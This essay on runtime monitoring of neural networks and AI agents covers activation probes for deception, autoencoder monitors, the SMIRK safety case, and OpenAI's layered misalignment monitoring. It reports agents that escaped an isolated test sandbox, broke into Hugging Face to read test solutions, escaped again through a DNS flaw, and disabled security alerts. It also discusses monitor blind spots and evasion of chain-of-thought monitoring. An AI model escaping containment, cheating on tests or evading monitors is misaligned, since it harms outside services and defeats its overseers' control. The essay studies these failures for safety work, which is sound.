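Treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the disease from returning, but clinical trials proved them wrong. Researchers also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not. A reviewer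 who accepts a monitor because its rule sounds sensible could make a similar mistake.

The strength of this comparison depends on how well people understand the causes involved. Structural engineers can justify a bridge from theory because they know the loads and materials to within small margins. Doctors often cannot justify a drug this way, and monitoring a neural network is more like medicine in this respect, because nobody has a theory that predicts which images the network will misread.

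Supporters of opaque monitors are especially doubtful about explanations of single decisions. A heat map might highlight part of a lung on an X-ray without showing whether the network responded to a shadow, the edge of a rib or the brightness of the film. A doctor who sees the highlight over a suspicious area may assume that the network responded to the same feature she noticed.

A well-known example seems to favour human-understandable monitoring. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. A doctor who used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have sent them home. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of opaque models reply that the network correctly predicted who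 would die under existing care, and that testing it on the doctors' decision about who needed intensive care would have exposed the mismatch. That is true, though it is less clear that anyone would have thought to run the test without first noticing the odd result about asthma.

This position therefore requires more evidence than one good test score. Developers of a medical system would have to name the specific decision they tested it for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. They would test it on data from several hospitals, look for circumstances in which its accuracy falls sharply, compare it with current practice in a trial that measures patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards. Developers of a car's monitor might run test drives in several cities, look for weather in which its detection rate falls sharply, and compare accidents with and without it.

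Critics point out that patients' health also depends on what doctors do with a system's output, so a less accurate system that doctors understand could help patients more than an accurate one that they misuse. This objection applies to any monitor that reports to a person, but barely applies to one that controls the brakes directly. Even when a monitor reports to a person, a trial that measured outcomes could show which system was better.

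### Three opaque monitors

Engineers who work with cameras also have a practical reason to accept opacity. Conventional safety monitors check properties that experts can write down, often using a second source of information. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a network that interprets images has no straightforward substitute to check it against, and rules about the values of its neurons would be opaque and uninformative to a safety engineer. Many engineers have therefore turned to monitors that learn from data.

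**Activation patterns.** Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, check whether a network is responding to an image as it responded to images in training. In the networks they study, a neuron's output is either zero or positive, so the monitor can record each neuron as off or on. For a layer of d neurons with outputs v₁ to v_d, the pattern for image x is

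pat(x) = (p₁, …, p_d), where pᵢ = 1 if vᵢ > 0 and pᵢ = 0 otherwise

After training, the engineers run the training images through the network again. For each class c, such as "car", they store the patterns of all the images that the network classified correctly, and call this set Z_c. In use, when the network assigns a new image to class c, the monitor compares the new pattern with the stored ones by Hamming distance H, the number of positions at which two patterns differ. It raises an alarm if even the closest stored pattern is too far away:

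min H(pat(x), p) > γ, taken over all p in Z_c

If γ is 1, the monitor treats 10110 and 10010, which differ in one place, as similar, but not 10110 and 00011, which differ in three. Ideally, a scooter that the network mistakes for a car would produce a pattern unlike any the monitor has stored for cars.

The engineers choose γ. Cheng and colleagues tried several values on a network that classifies handwritten digits with an error rate of 1.19 per cent. The last column below follows from the other figures but does not appear in their results.

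| γ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms where the network was wrong | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

They draw attention to the bottom row, where the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4 per cent of images and nearly a third of its alarms are genuine. A safety case would also have to include the monitor's miss rate at this setting, which is about five errors in six.

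Cheng and colleagues think their monitor is easier to certify than a statistical detector because any pattern it reports as new is certainly new. Real roads, they argue, will differ from any test set, which undermines claims based on probabilities. This argument poses a difficulty for the case for opaque monitors with measured performance, which relies on such claims. However, a new pattern can accompany a correct answer, so the monitor's report does not establish that an error has occurred.

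Later designs record more detail. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a version that uses two bits per neuron to record which of several intervals the neuron's value falls in. A tutorial, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), notes that the Hamming distance no longer has a physical interpretation when several bits are used per neuron. With one bit, the distance is the number of neurons that have switched on or off.

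**Autoencoders.** An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers while the other tries to rebuild the image from that list. Engineers train the pair on ordinary images until the copies are close to the originals. In use, the monitor measures the average squared difference between the n pixel values of the original, xⱼ, and those of the copy, x′ⱼ:

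r(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

An autoencoder's compressed list of numbers cannot hold every detail of an image, so training favours whatever is common in the training images. An autoencoder trained on pedestrians should therefore rebuild another pedestrian fairly well and a traffic cone badly. The monitor raises an alarm if the reconstruction error r(x) exceeds a threshold θ. This error depends only on the image, so it would be the same however well the monitored network performed.

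**Linear probes.** The simplest activation probe turns the weighted sum described earlier into a score. With a as the list of a language model's activations, w as the weights and b as a constant, the score is

s = σ(w · a + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. To find w and b, engineers collect texts and label each one y = 1 if it has the property they care about, such as deception, and y = 0 if it does not. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to minimise

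−Σ [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The engineers can then run the probe on harmless conversations and set the alarm threshold so that, for example, only one in 1,000 of them exceeds it.

A language model produces a new list of activations for every token, or piece of a word, so engineers also have to combine many scores into one. If they take the average, a single deceptive sentence may barely change the score of a long answer. If they take the maximum, any one token can cause a false alarm. If each token has an independent one in 100,000 chance of doing so, an answer of 2,000 tokens will set off a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time.

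Probes also take little compute to run. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe that reads 8,000 of them adds about 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with billions for a large model. This makes it practical to monitor every conversation. OpenAI is among the developers that use probes.

Engineers can train an activation-pattern monitor or an autoencoder on ordinary data alone, without the examples of failure that a probe needs. However, these monitors react to anything unusual, whether or not it is harmful.

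### SMIRK, a safety case with an autoencoder

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives an example of a complete safety argument that uses an opaque monitor. SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system, runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its operating conditions are deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

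SMIRK's radar detects an object and works out the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks that part of the image, and a few common-sense rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes, at full force, only if the detection passes these checks, so an alarm from the autoencoder prevents braking. The monitor in the invented pedestrian case was meant to catch pedestrians that the network had missed. SMIRK's autoencoder cannot do this, because it examines only the parts of the image where the network has already detected a pedestrian.

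The developers chose this design after analysing two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, their term for braking hard for something that is not a pedestrian, can also kill, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The autoencoder protects against ghost braking.

When the developers gave the autoencoder whole images, the background obscured the differences between objects, so they cropped each image to the supposed pedestrian and stretched the result to a standard shape. They set the threshold using simulated cylinders as the unfamiliar objects. The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so it operates only when the object is at least 10 metres away. Once it has rejected an object, it continues to reject that object in later images.

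A separate team of engineers then tested the system on 208,884 simulated images. The images showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which the developers had used in training. The table gives four of the six performance requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
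| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. With the autoencoder, which rejected every cube and pyramid, SMIRK met all four limits. It had no difficulty meeting the other two requirements, on speed and on locating pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.

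For the measure in the last row, the developers' list of requirements allows no more than 1 per cent of five-image sequences to have more than one miss, but their results apply a limit of 3 per cent. By the stricter limit, the network alone passes and the version with the autoencoder fails.

The autoencoder also discarded many correct detections. Within 80 metres, it reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. In the terms used earlier, its detection rate for false detections was 93 per cent and its false alarm rate was only 1.8 per cent, yet just one alarm in ten was genuine because the network was seldom wrong to begin with.

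The published figures also show that 2,546 of the network's 2,762 correct detections that the autoencoder discarded were of the construction worker, and that all 2,762 were within 50 metres of the car. The autoencoder presumably discarded the detections of him because his clothes looked unlike those in its training images. Anyone can find this pattern by subtracting one column from another, without knowing how an autoencoder works, which is a point in favour of the second position. The figures do not show which feature of his appearance was responsible, or who else might share it.

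Tests of the whole system went better. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker. It avoided a collision in 23, and in the other two the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres from the car. It never braked for a geometric shape. But 25 scenarios are too few to show how often a wrongly rejected image would keep the car from braking for the construction worker.

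Three claims in the safety case depend on the component that contains the autoencoder. The first is that SMIRK rejects objects unlike its training data. The other two are that, in use, the system monitors faulty inputs and outputs well enough and responds to them acceptably, which here means leaving the driver in control. The developers don't explain the autoencoder's individual decisions, but they do want an assessor to be able to follow the evidence. For example, they chose a simple measure of accuracy partly because an assessor would find it easier to interpret. It counts a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover.

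The developers claim that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow operating conditions, and they acknowledge its limits. They have not systematically analysed how the case would apply to a real car. Almost nothing but the clouds varies in the simulated scenes. The only unfamiliar objects are five geometric shapes, such as cubes and pyramids, so a perfect record against them is weak evidence of how the system would handle deer or windblown plastic. All the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, and the developers accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. They also leave out deliberate attacks and the effect of other driver-assistance systems in the same car.

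### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The construction worker illustrates the main technical objection to monitors of this kind. An autoencoder detects unfamiliar images, while a safety case needs to know about wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, set out the difference formally. If f_N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) the correct one, the network's scope is

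S = {x : f_N(x) = f(x)}

A perfect monitor would raise an alarm on every input outside S and on no others. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would instead raise an alarm on every input from outside the distribution that produced the training data. The two differ when the network handles an unfamiliar input correctly, because the detector raises a needless alarm, which in SMIRK would stop the car from braking for a real person. They also differ when the network gets a familiar input wrong, because the detector raises no alarm.

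Engineers also struggle to say how different an input must be to count as unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. After the first step, the images were visibly different, but the network still got most of them right. Engineers have to choose whether to count those images as out of distribution, and a monitor's measured performance depends on that choice.

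To test how much this matters in practice, they paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, images. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained images that were brighter, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images deliberately altered to fool the network. They tested six monitors on the 54 combinations this produced with two network designs, and calculated how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would have caught. They concluded that very good scores for out-of-distribution detection can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors by these scores does not identify the one that catches the most errors. Monitors also improved when engineers left out training images that the network had misclassified, an approach Cheng and colleagues had already used.

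Their remedy is to score monitors on the errors they catch, which is easy when a test set has labels. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, however familiar the input. This criticism does not refute the second position, but it changes what its supporters have to measure. To support the claim in the pedestrian tree that a monitor raises an alarm on most misses, they would need to measure the share of actual misses that an autoencoder flags, rather than the share of unfamiliar images, even if that were 99 per cent.

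When a monitor is measured on how well it detects errors, the scope S is specific to one network. If engineers retrain that network, even on the same images, it may make different mistakes, and the detection rate in the safety case will no longer describe the network in the car. They would have to measure the rate again after every update, which is not necessary when measuring unfamiliarity.

Engineers can also train a monitor to predict errors directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one that learns from cases in which an object detector missed a person, rather than using unfamiliarity as a proxy for error. Like a probe, it needs labelled examples of the failure. Engineers can easily collect examples of missed pedestrians by running the detector on images in which people are already labelled. Real examples of a language model intending harm are much rarer, which is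 why Anthropic's sketch relied on models trained to misbehave.

Checking whether an input is unfamiliar is still useful when nobody has measured performance on inputs like it. Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, now treat unfamiliarity as one of three complementary things to monitor. Their example is a network that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. One monitor checks whether the aircraft is within its operating conditions, another looks for images that meet those conditions but differ from the training data, and a third looks for signs of an error in the network's internal states or outputs. An error rate measured on clear approaches is weak evidence about performance on a runway under fresh snow, but an out-of-distribution detector can alert the pilot that the tests did not cover the situation.

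## The case for relying on neither kind alone

Dario and colleagues give their landing aircraft three monitors because each can catch problems that the others miss. Supporters of the third position extend this idea by assuming that any monitor, readable or opaque, will eventually miss a dangerous failure. They want a safety case that still holds when this happens. They therefore combine different kinds of monitor and limit what the system can do, so that a missed failure causes as little harm as possible.

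Engineers who certify aircraft, trains and cars tend to think a safety case shouldn't rely on either kind of monitoring alone. Some AI researchers agree because they doubt that anyone will soon have a reliable test for deception. OpenAI moved toward this view in 2026, after its agents broke into another company's servers.

### Simple safeguards around a learned component

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), by contributors from companies including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF, distinguishes faults from failures. A fault is a cause that may lead to failure, and a failure is a situation in which the system no longer does its job, so a fault in one component need not make the whole system fail. The paper treats explainability and resilience, roughly the ability to keep working despite a fault, as separate challenges, and it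 discusses the system as a whole only under resilience.

The safeguard that stops a fault from becoming a failure can be simple. SMIRK's rules reject pedestrians detected in mid-air, and Zhao and colleagues describe a system that falls back on a classifier engineers can verify. In the invented pedestrian case, the engineers could cap the car's speed at 30 km/h on busy streets. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a collision at 30 km/h involves (30/50)², or 36 per cent, of the energy of one at 50 km/h. An assessor can check this calculation without knowing anything about neural networks, and the result is the same whether fog, glare or an unusual coat caused the miss.

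Developers of language models have fewer limits of this kind to choose from. Delseny and colleagues considered only models that finish learning before they enter service. Engineers can usually specify a safe speed or altitude for the machines those models control, but nobody can write an equivalent rule that covers every harmful computer program. Developers can still limit which files a model can open, which commands it can run and whether it can reach the internet. These limits are easy to state, but OpenAI found them hard to build correctly.

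Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, came to favour layers for a different reason. His *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that the tools used to study a model's internal computation make errors too, and that finding no sign of deception does not prove there is none. The missing features in Anthropic's sketch are an example of this problem. Nanda criticised the idea that, because a deceptive model could fake its behaviour but not its internal states, only interpretability could expose it. He was no more confident in methods that examine only behaviour. He wanted researchers to treat interpretability as one layer among several, and he did not expect even the combination to be highly reliable.

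### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model were taking an internal cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and read test solutions stored there. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*, the company had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running during the test.

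By August, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to more activity involving tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing being monitored. OpenAI described three safeguards that reinforce one another: alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security measures limit what a model can reach, and monitoring detects harmful actions that still occur.

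OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover use of the model after training.

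Under the guidelines, several senior managers would also review the safety case, and each could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The veto would give these assessors real power, but they would all work for the developer. Training would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be a very large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, though he was unsure they would be enough.

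OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the balance between safeguards changes over a model's life. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what the model can do. It also cuts the training computers off from the live internet. People who use the finished model for work need it to have more access, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and system-level controls. The company writes that "if one layer fails, others help prevent harm", or at least limit the consequences or alert someone.

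### The monitoring system, layer by layer

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The early layers use little computing power and the later ones use more. NDTV Profit and Diario TI also describe how the layers work.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible and accepts extra false alarms. It also passes on a random 5 per cent of the activity the probes do not flag, because it is still finding out whether they can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment.

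Frontier reinforcement learning runs and all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass the probes and go straight to layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which is ambiguous because "sensitivity" is also a technical term for detection rate. The probes might flag too much in these settings or catch too little.

At layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. For work that skips the probes, the model does this review at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for this work, which matters because an agent may act for a long time before its turn ends.

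If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over at layer 2. It can read the first agent's full history, find out what a test was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it poses no immediate danger.

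Layer 3 covers sensitive work, including training runs, tests and internal use of Codex. The system compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For other work, the investigator can alert a person directly from layer 2.

The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some pause the affected work automatically. OpenAI limits round-the-clock paging because of false alarms. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other work go out during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic.

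OpenAI uses opaque probes first, then language models that can give reasons for their alarms. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes first and then a language model, but to detect misuse by people rather than misalignment in the monitored model.

### Layers in sequence

It would be natural to assume that four layers miss far less than one, but these layers form a sequence. If an early layer wrongly clears an agent's activity, the later ones usually never see it. Suppose that the probes flag 90 per cent of hazardous sessions, and that the reviewer and the investigator each pass on 90 per cent of the hazardous sessions they receive. These figures are invented. With the 5 per cent sample, the reviewer receives 90.5 per cent of the hazardous sessions, and the share that reaches a person is

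0.905 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

The benefit of this sequence is fewer false alarms. If the probes flag 10 per cent of harmless sessions, the reviewer receives 14.5 per cent of them, including the sample. If the reviewer and the investigator each pass on a tenth of the harmless sessions they receive, only about 0.15 per cent reach a person. The sequence makes monitoring practical, but an assessor should not count it as four independent chances to catch the same failure.

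The random sample also lets engineers estimate how many hazards the probes miss. If the reviewer reads 50,000 sessions drawn at random from a million that the probes passed, and finds ten hazards, the probes probably missed about 200. OpenAI can thus use a monitor that reads text to check the opaque probes. The estimate will be too low, however, if whatever made the probes miss a hazard also makes the reviewer miss it.

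### When two monitors miss for the same reason

Using several monitors reduces misses when any one of them can raise the alarm alone. Suppose two such monitors examine the same 10,000 hazards and each misses 1,000, or 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, the second monitor misses a tenth of the 1,000 that got past the first, so together they miss 100, or 1 per cent.

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as fog that obscures both their cameras. This cause defeats both monitors on the same 500 hazards. Each also misses 500 of the remaining 9,500 for reasons of its own, and about 26 of these coincide by chance (500 × 500 / 9,500). Together they miss about 526 hazards, or 5.3 per cent. In general, if each monitor misses a share m of hazards, and a share s of those misses has a common cause, both miss

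J = sm + ((1 − s)m)² / (1 − sm)

The first term covers hazards that defeat both for the shared reason, and the second covers coincidences among the rest. With m at 10 per cent, the results are:

| Share of each monitor's misses with a common cause | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| All | 10.0% |

If half the misses have a common cause, adding a third monitor with the same weakness only reduces the joint miss rate from 5.3 to 5.0 per cent. Redesigning the original two so that only a tenth of their misses have a common cause reduces the joint rate to 1.8 per cent. Engineers gain more from monitors that fail for different reasons than from extra copies of the same kind. This favours combining an activation probe with a monitor that reads text, since they examine different material, but engineers still have to measure how often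 both miss the same hazard.

The October post gives no detection rates, as Diario TI points out, so nobody outside OpenAI can place its system in this table. The system's monitors may share causes of failure. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which might share blind spots with the agents they check. The reviewer and the investigators also rely heavily on what the agent writes, so they all lose the same clue if its chain of thought omits a plan. OpenAI found its newer GPT-6.2 Astra model better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Probes might still detect such a plan from the activations, but frontier training runs do not use them. Network logs do not depend on what the agent writes, but the system compares them with the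 transcript only after the reviewer has flagged something.

A single mistake can also both cause a problem and disable the alert that would reveal it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

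Training can also be a common cause of monitor failure if it teaches a model to hide misconduct from every monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example, and keeps the example in training. This avoids one way of teaching concealment, but it lets the model keep any reward it earned by misbehaving.

### The replay and the September alert

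To test the new monitors, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents with the October system running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene before the agents reached any outside service.

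The replay is weaker evidence than a blind test would be, because OpenAI's engineers strengthened the system in response to this incident and knew exactly what the agents had done. Even if nobody tuned a monitor to this recording, the engineers had good reason to look for similar behaviour, so the result is a poor guide to how well the system would detect an attack they had not imagined. The replay also covers only one incident, and a system that caught half of all such escapes would pass a single test half the time. Replaying an attack also does not show how often the system raises false alarms on harmless work.

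The claim that staff could have stopped the agents also depends on someone responding to the alert. The July agents were taking a test, and according to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training go out at any hour. Under those rules, an alert on a Friday evening might wait until Monday morning, a delay about twice as long as the 30 hours' warning, unless it was one of the critical alerts that pause work automatically. OpenAI also ran the replay and reported the result itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

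In a blind test, outsiders would choose the incidents and hide them in ordinary traffic without telling the monitoring team what to expect or when. They would then count the misses and false alarms. Anthropic's sketch included a contest between two teams for a similar reason. OpenAI has allowed some outside testing. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, tested the version in use in July and found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

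The alert in September is better evidence because the monitors caught a real containment failure, not a staged one. During a training run, a model exploited an error in the setup of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get online from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused this type of training for its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

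It is still a single success, and OpenAI can only report escapes that someone noticed. The incident also weakens the containment half of the argument, because models had now escaped from supposedly isolated environments twice in about three months, each time through a flaw OpenAI had not already found. A safety case that treats isolation as the simple, dependable layer would have to address both escapes as defeaters.

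### Which layer carries the argument

A critic could object that layering hides which layer the safety argument depends on. A safety case that cites alignment training, sandboxes, probes and reviewers may look strong because the list is long, even if the evidence for each item is thin. The people responsible for one layer may also accept a gap because they expect another layer to cover it. In the July test, safety depended almost entirely on containment. A statement that OpenAI used both containment and monitoring could have been true of the company and still misled an assessor about that test.

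Layered safeguards can also make evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that safeguards that block a model's actions limit what the company can learn about how the model would behave without them. A month without incidents might mean that the model behaved well, or that a safeguard stopped it before it did anything visible. In the second case, removing the safeguard to give the model more access would also remove what had prevented incidents.

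Supporters can reply that the fault lies in how someone has written the case, and that a good one makes each layer a separate claim. A case for an agent in training might, in outline, look like this invented example:

- Claim 1: The agent will not cause serious harm outside the company.
  - Claim 1.1: It seldom attempts anything harmful. Evidence: tests designed to provoke such attempts.
  - Claim 1.2: Containment stops most attempts. Evidence: attacks on the sandbox by people and models.
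  - Claim 1.3: If the agent gets out, someone receives an alert in time to stop it. Evidence: blind tests of the monitors and of the staff who respond.
  - Claim 1.4: Whatever defeats one safeguard seldom defeats the others. Evidence: tests in which engineers disable each safeguard in turn and record what the rest catch.
  - Defeater for claim 1.4: the agent may recognise a test and behave differently.

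Claim 1.4 corresponds to s in the formula. Without it, an assessor has no grounds for multiplying the miss rates of the other safeguards. Disabling one safeguard at a time would also answer the objection, because the assessor could see how much protection was lost each time. OpenAI has a method that could supply some of this evidence. It gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to find ways to make a model misbehave, then tests whether the company's safeguards would still detect and contain the misbehaviour. OpenAI plans to make these audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

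The defeater is harder to answer. OpenAI says that models are getting better at noticing when a test environment is artificial. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what many people would expect. The tests made the safeguards look worse than they were in real use, but the finding still means that test results do not transfer directly to real use.

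monika_j and Hobbhahn also divide the argument into separate claims. For monitoring inside a company, they propose testing whether monitors cover every setting, whether they would detect a serious incident, and whether people have grounds to trust the monitors themselves. OpenAI's July test would have failed the claim about coverage before anyone needed to measure a detection rate.

Outsiders are beginning to examine such claims. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assessments will complement OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good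 Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of assessors but says they have less access than the employee-level access pledged by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

A deeper criticism is that layers may manage a dangerous model without making it any safer. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts layered defences as a precaution, but not as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get around restrictions and become better at it. He thinks developers should use what monitors catch to find the underlying problem, because if they only patch each incident, the next model may fail in a way that the patches don't cover. A layered safety case can address this criticism by requiring developers to investigate the cause of an alarm before training continues, but using several layers doesn't by itself ensure that they investigate.

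OpenAI has also proposed limits on how capable models become. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each set level of capability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. A developer that could no longer monitor its models well enough would have to stop at that level, whatever other safeguards it had. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

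## Do human reviewers understand what monitors tell them?

In the last step of OpenAI's monitoring system, a person reads an alert and decides what to do about it. Anthropic's sketch also relies on people to study the transcript after an alarm. If these reviewers misread what they see, a readable monitor offers little more than a bare score, and the main argument for understandable monitors fails. The argument for opaque monitors depends less on reviewers' understanding, though it still requires someone to respond sensibly to an alarm.

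A reviewer who understands a monitor can predict whether it will raise an alarm in a case she has not seen, tell a sound alarm from a false one, and say what would change its verdict. With the pedestrian monitor's low-contrast rule, for example, she expects an alarm in fog, recognises that an alarm in an empty grey tunnel is false, and knows that a little more contrast would have prevented it. Feeling informed is a poor test of understanding, because people can find an explanation clear and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

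Researchers have tested all of these abilities, but seldom on safety monitors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on AI oversight as either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or purely conceptual work. The experiments below use board-game positions, apartment prices, X-rays and school maths, so they provide only indirect evidence for a safety case.

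### Predicting what a rule will do

Engineers can write rules for an autonomous system in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. For example, G[0,20](d ≥ 2) means the distance d to an opponent must be at least 2 at every moment from time 0 to time 20. F[0,20](flag) means the agent must reach the flag at some moment in that period. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the system broke such a formula would have a fully readable rule.

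In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can work out what these formulas allow. Their 62 participants included members of the public and researchers who specialise in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. They had to decide whether each specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game for the blue team, whether no plan could meet it, or whether some plan could meet it and still let blue lose.

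On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would give 33 per cent, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they had found one winning plan. For example, an agent can satisfy F[0,20](flag) by reaching the flag and then walking into an opponent, which a person who has pictured only the successful run will miss. An assessor who made the same mistake would approve a monitor whose rule allows some failures.

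Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28), and the 13 participants most familiar with them were as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

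These results count against, but do not refute, the premise that reviewers who know a rule can work out how it will behave on new inputs, which is part of the case for understandable monitors. The participants were new to the game, and even the shortest specification had 17 symbols, which makes it harder to take in than Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests. They also had to reason about every possible plan. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data that Greenman and colleagues had collected from students and researchers who already knew a related logic and only had to say whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those people did better, perhaps partly because they chose between two answers instead of three. An investigator examining a single case usually faces this easier kind of question, while an assessor has to reason about all the cases that could arise.

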